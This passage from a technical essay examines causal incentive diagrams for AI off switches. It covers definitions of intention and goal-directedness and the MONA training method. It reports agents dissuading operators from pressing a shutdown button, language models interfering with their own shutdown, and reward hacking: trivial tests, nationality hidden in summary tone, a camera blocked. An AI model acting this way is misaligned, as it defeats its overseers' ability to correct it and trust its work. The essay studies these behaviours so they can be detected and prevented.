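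Even where the theorem applies, the recovered model may not be enough to determine the agent's incentives. It predicts the next state but doesn't generally show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, so it would still be unclear whether the light causes the operator's worry or the worry causes the light. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem proves that the policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it. The recovered model also describes the true environment, not the agent's beliefs. To recover those beliefs, a researcher would have to assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model.

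Carey raises practical objections to relying on the 2024 theorem. Present systems can't adapt to every change, so they may not have the required model. If they do, it may be spread over millions of weights and hard to read. The theorem also covers only the effects of interventions, so the agent may be unable to answer questions that compare two hypothetical worlds, such as how the same job would have gone with each of two methods.

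The 2025 method needs only the agent's behaviour, not its weights. But to learn how operators respond to persuasion, a tester would have to give the agent goals such as getting the button pressed, and rely on it to pursue them competently.

### Single decisions and fixed graphs

The theorems about incentives assume a single decision, so an analyst has to fill in the agent's later choices. In the running example with s = 2, the policy for D2 determines what the agent wants at D1:

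| Policy at D2 | Utility if pressed | Utility if unpressed | Best choice at D1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| obey the button | 2 | 10 | dissuade |
| always carry on | 0 | 10 | dissuade |
| always stop | 2 | 0 | provoke |
| do the opposite of what the button asks | 0 | 0 | leave |

The utilities exclude the cost of interfering. An agent that expects to stop whether or not the button is pressed has an incentive to cause a press, and one that expects to continue if the button is pressed and stop if it is not has no control incentive.

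Carey's thesis therefore distinguishes incentives by whether they exist under every policy for the other decisions, some policy, every optimal policy, or some optimal policy. For example, if a lock's combination is 9-9, an agent that enters 9 first has a control incentive on the second digit, but an agent that enters 8 first does not, because the second digit no longer matters.

A missing path rules out all four kinds of incentive. Carey proves that if the diagram has no path from one decision through the button to the utility when the other decisions are treated as ordinary variables, no policy for those decisions can create a control incentive. A guarantee that relies on balanced payoffs is weaker, because it can fail when the agent's later policy changes. At s = 10, an agent that will obey the button has no control incentive. If it will instead ignore the button, a press will lower its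 utility from 10 to 0, so it will again have a reason to prevent the press.

The graph must also stay fixed. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to represent relationships that change over time in causal diagrams. An agent that can't contact its operator today might get an email account next week, which would add a route from its decisions to the button. The graph also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show an operator's trust affecting an agent's behaviour and that behaviour affecting the operator's trust. An analyst can use separate variables for each day, but the conclusions then cover only the days in the diagram.

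An analyst who foresees a new route can include it from the start. Holtman's model of the car factory lets the agent send commands to any device or subagent that might ever exist, and a command to one that doesn't exist has no effect. A diagram could similarly include messages from an email account that the agent doesn't have yet, and a variable for whether it has one. The diagram would then show a path through the button, and the analyst would have to withhold the certificate or explain why the agent will never get the account.

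## Applying definitions for optimal agents to trained models

A control incentive is a property of the optimal policies for a stated objective. Even if the causal graph is accurate, a trained model may not follow any of those policies. Its training may have stopped short of an optimum, or the model may have learned to pursue something other than the objective its developers scored it on.

### What an incentive predicts about training

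In the running example with s = 2, dissuading the operator yields 8.2 on average and leaving them alone yields 6. If a model sometimes tries dissuasion during training, reinforcement learning will tend to make it do so more often, but it can't reinforce behavior the model never tries. We can therefore use a control incentive to predict which way further training and wider exploration will push a model, but not what a particular model does now.

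A guarantee based on a missing path also holds for policies that aren't optimal, because the soundness proof covers them too. But it doesn't cover a model that has learned a goal different from the training score.

The video game CoinRun is a standard example of such a difference. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use it in *The Reasons that Agents Act* to test their definition of intention. An agent learned to play levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Collecting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so the reward couldn't determine which of the two the agent would learn to pursue.

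The same thing could happen with an off switch. Suppose nobody presses the button during training. A model that aims to finish its task unless someone objects then gets the same score as one that aims to finish it regardless. The second model has a reason to dissuade operators only after deployment, when they do press the button. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) summarises a 2023 argument by Krakovna and Kramar that an agent which learns a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark notes that this argument requires the agent to have acquired some goal that fits its training, but doesn't require it to be optimal.

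### Whether the agent is the model or its training process

It isn't obvious which system an incentive diagram describes when a training process produces a model that then stops learning. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test: an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

In their example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and with probability 0.9 the cheese is on the right. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, the mouse starts going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, however well it blocks the water, because it doesn't adapt when the pipe gets wider.

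The test can also separate what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means to something else. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in how slippery the ice is, so its position mattered only as a means. An experimenter could change an agent's environment so that the button no longer affects its task. If the agent still adapted its behaviour to how easily operators could be persuaded, it would seem to value the state of the button itself.

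By this test, a reinforcement learning process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because a frozen policy doesn't adapt when the effects of its actions change. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction between a thermostat and its designers. An installed thermostat would keep switching on a heater that had started to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that.

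If a model argues against being switched off, developers could investigate why by training a second model with operators who can't be persuaded. If the second model doesn't argue, training probably selected the first model's arguments for their effect on operators. This would explain where the behaviour came from, but it wouldn't show that the finished model has any aim concerning the off switch.

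The procedure still assumes optimality. Kenton and colleagues prove that it recovers the correct diagram if agents respond optimally to every relevant change and don't switch between equally good policies without a reason. A training process that gets stuck could fail the test even though its objective rewards adapting.

### Defining what an agent intends

Intention concerns the reasons for the policy an agent actually follows, so it is closer than an incentive to what people want to know about a trained model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose roughly that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. They work out what the agent would have done instead by assuming that it maximises expected utility.

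Ward and colleagues refine this idea by saying that an agent intends to cause an outcome if some alternative action would have been at least as good, had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get it anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

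For a policy π and an alternative π̂, the main condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}],$$

where $Y_\pi$ holds the variables in Y to the values they would take under π. The full definition applies this only in the settings of the exogenous variables where the agent intends the outcome, and requires both Y and those settings to be minimal. In the running example, dissuading yields 8.2. Leaving the operator alone while the button responds as though the agent had dissuaded them yields 9.2, so the agent intends to influence the button. The test for a control incentive does the reverse: it keeps the agent's action and changes the button.

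The restriction to particular settings corrects a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition of intending to bring about an outcome. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that earns utility whenever its user is watching, including when the user has fallen asleep with the app on. The earlier definition can count the sleeping user's "watching" as intended, although the recommender can't influence it. The newer definition excludes this case, and it also excludes the inaction of an operator with ε = 10, who never presses the button, whatever the agent does.

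An agent can also act for several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. For example, the noisy working method is faster and also drowns out the operator's alarm. An agent that maximises ordinary utility gets 10.1 from it. Working quietly would yield 9.2 if the button responded as it does to noise, 6.5 if quiet work were as fast, and 10.1 only if both were true. This agent therefore intends both the speed and the effect on the button. A path-specific agent scores the noisy method at 6.5 and would score quiet work the same if it were as fast, so it intends only the speed, even though it does the same thing to the operator.

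Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as a control incentive. But the graph and the utility must be the agent's own, and nobody knows either with certainty for a trained model.

### Testing intention by intervention

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition that doesn't require knowing the agent's beliefs and utility. The tester guarantees the outcome and observes whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that this definition agrees with the first if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain.

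When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the CoinRun agent, it still went to the end of the level, so it hadn't been going there to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied positions did change course. The test therefore detects a difference between the agents that isn't apparent from the reward function.

The tester intervenes on the language model GPT-4 by changing the prompt. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that the model had intended to get the user to seek help.

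The same test failed when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the definition implies that the model had intended to teach the user. The added sentence may instead have revealed what the instructions were for, or made the model weigh harmlessness more heavily against helpfulness. In either case, the intervention changed more than the outcome it was supposed to guarantee.

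A tester who told a model that its off switch had been disconnected would face the same difficulty. The message might make the model suspect a test, or draw its attention to a switch it had not been considering.

### Why behaviour near an off switch has several explanations

Some language models have interfered with their own shutdown in experiments, though ambiguous instructions seem to explain much of this, as noted earlier. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *Instrumental Choices* that learned associations could also produce such interference without any instrumental reason.

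Suppose a model keeps telling its operator that all is well, and the operator presses the button less often as a result. Four explanations fit this behaviour, but they predict different responses to further changes:

| Why the model reassures the operator | Stops if a press no longer affects its task? | Stops if the operator's ratings no longer count? | Stops if someone rewords the instruction? |
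|---|---|---|---|
| to prevent a press | yes | no | no |
| to get good ratings, with fewer presses as a side effect | no | yes | no |
| it misread "report progress" as "report only good news" | no | no | yes |
| out of habit | no | no | no |

The model says the same thing in every row, so we need the experiments, not just logs of the original behaviour, to distinguish the rows. The experiments work only if the model understands each change and the change has no other effect on it. A model might also have two of these reasons at once, in which case removing one might not stop the behaviour.

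### Measuring goal-directedness

Another approach is to ask how well a goal predicts what a system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For each level of expected utility that a policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. They then choose whichever of these policies best predicts the system's decisions, and compare it with random guessing:

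$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^m}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_D \Big(\log \pi^m(D\mid pa_D)-\log\tfrac{1}{|D|}\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi^m$ ranges over those most random policies and |D| is the number of options at decision D. For a mouse that heads towards its cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese has a MEG of 0.69. MEG doesn't assume an optimal agent, so it suits trained models better than the incentive definitions do.

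When the goal is unknown, the method searches for the utility function that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid world where an agent must reach a goal without being blown over a cliff. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four, optimal policies became less goal-directed with respect to the true reward, because easier success is weaker evidence of optimisation. Goal-directedness with respect to the best-fitting utility function stayed higher, because the policies headed for the nearest goal squares, as they would have if only those squares had counted.

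A high score for goal-directedness towards the off switch likewise doesn't distinguish control from a side effect. Suppose an agent can leave the operator alone, dissuade them, provoke them or work noisily. Under the formula, always leaving the operator alone scores 0.04, while always dissuading them and always working noisily both score 0.69 because they make a press equally unlikely.

The result also depends on the variables the analyst chooses. MacDermott and colleagues note that any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. The score can change in new situations, where a wrongly learned goal matters most.

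### Goal-directedness in language models

A model may fail to pursue a goal because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, allow for this by comparing a model's performance with what its abilities should make possible:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

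A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower, using measurements whose error has a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers first test how accurately the model estimates heights when that is its only task, then simulate how tall a tower it should be able to build with that accuracy.

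"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, using tasks with three to five blocks and 30 runs per setting. Most models were not fully goal-directed, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the results show that a model may not fully use its ability to serve an objective. A model might leave its off switch alone for the same reason, which would be little reassurance if its developers were training it to be more persistent.

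Motivational prompts helped only somewhat. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) found no detectable effect of describing incentives in a prompt (p = 0.62) in an experiment with 240 runs and two language models. Writing an incentive into a prompt therefore doesn't ensure that the model acts on it. Su cites causal influence diagrams as a way to describe the incentives a system already has, but designs a scheme for allocating computing resources and permissions to agents instead of analysing a diagram.

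Models can also act as though they had a control incentive that is absent. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, no causal path led from having the key to reaching the goal, so the task gave no control incentive on the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it.

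Arghal and colleagues argue that researchers need to look inside models as well as study their behaviour. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the model's planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with both. A similar probe might help show whether a model represents a press of the off switch when it decides what to tell its operator, but a model could represent a press without trying to prevent it.

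### Training on one step at a time

*MONA* changes the training reward instead of trying to infer what a model pursues. It scores each action by its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, and ignores later rewards. The overseer can consider the future, but must judge the action by its expected usefulness, not its observed consequences.

The researchers compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both the same rewards:

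- **Writing tests and code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests covered their correctness but not how much of the problem they checked. Over ten training runs, the ordinary agents learned to write trivial tests, which earned high rewards for bad code. The MONA agents earned less reward but did better on separate, thorough tests.
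- **Reviewing loans.** The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow 70% of the time. The ordinary agents learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agents' performance fell sharply and the MONA agents' did not.
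- **Pushing blocks.** In a grid world, an agent earned 1 for each block it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a block go in. The ordinary agent blocked the camera with one block so that it could score with both. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

In a further loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the researchers based approval on those decisions. The agent learned to influence the copy through the summary's tone, and the hidden use of nationality returned. Making approval depend on an action's effects restores the causal path that the method is meant to remove.

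In the running example, the payoffs of 2 and 10 arrive only after D2. If each decision is one step, dissuading the operator has an immediate reward of −1 and leaving them alone has 0, so without approval, training favours leaving them alone. But if the overseer bases approval on the payoff they expect each action to lead to, and realises that dissuasion makes a press less likely, dissuading scores 8.2 again. The overseer therefore has to disapprove of manipulation when they recognise it. If they don't foresee how a reassuring message will affect the operator, MONA at least doesn't reward the message for its later effect.

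The agent also has a control incentive on the approval. If the operator is also the overseer, a single reassuring message might both win their approval and stop them from pressing the off switch. MONA doesn't address such one-step manipulation, so the MONA paper recommends combining the method with better oversight and keeping each step short enough for people to evaluate.

Agents trained with MONA also miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts thought was a blunder until they saw how well it worked. MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. For this reason, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for later ones whose plans people can't reliably check.

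They also say that MONA removes reinforcement learning's incentive for multi-step plans but doesn't guarantee that the model won't follow one. A model might have a habit of reassuring its operators before this training begins. If the habit had no effect on the immediate reward or the approval, MONA would create no incentive to remove it.
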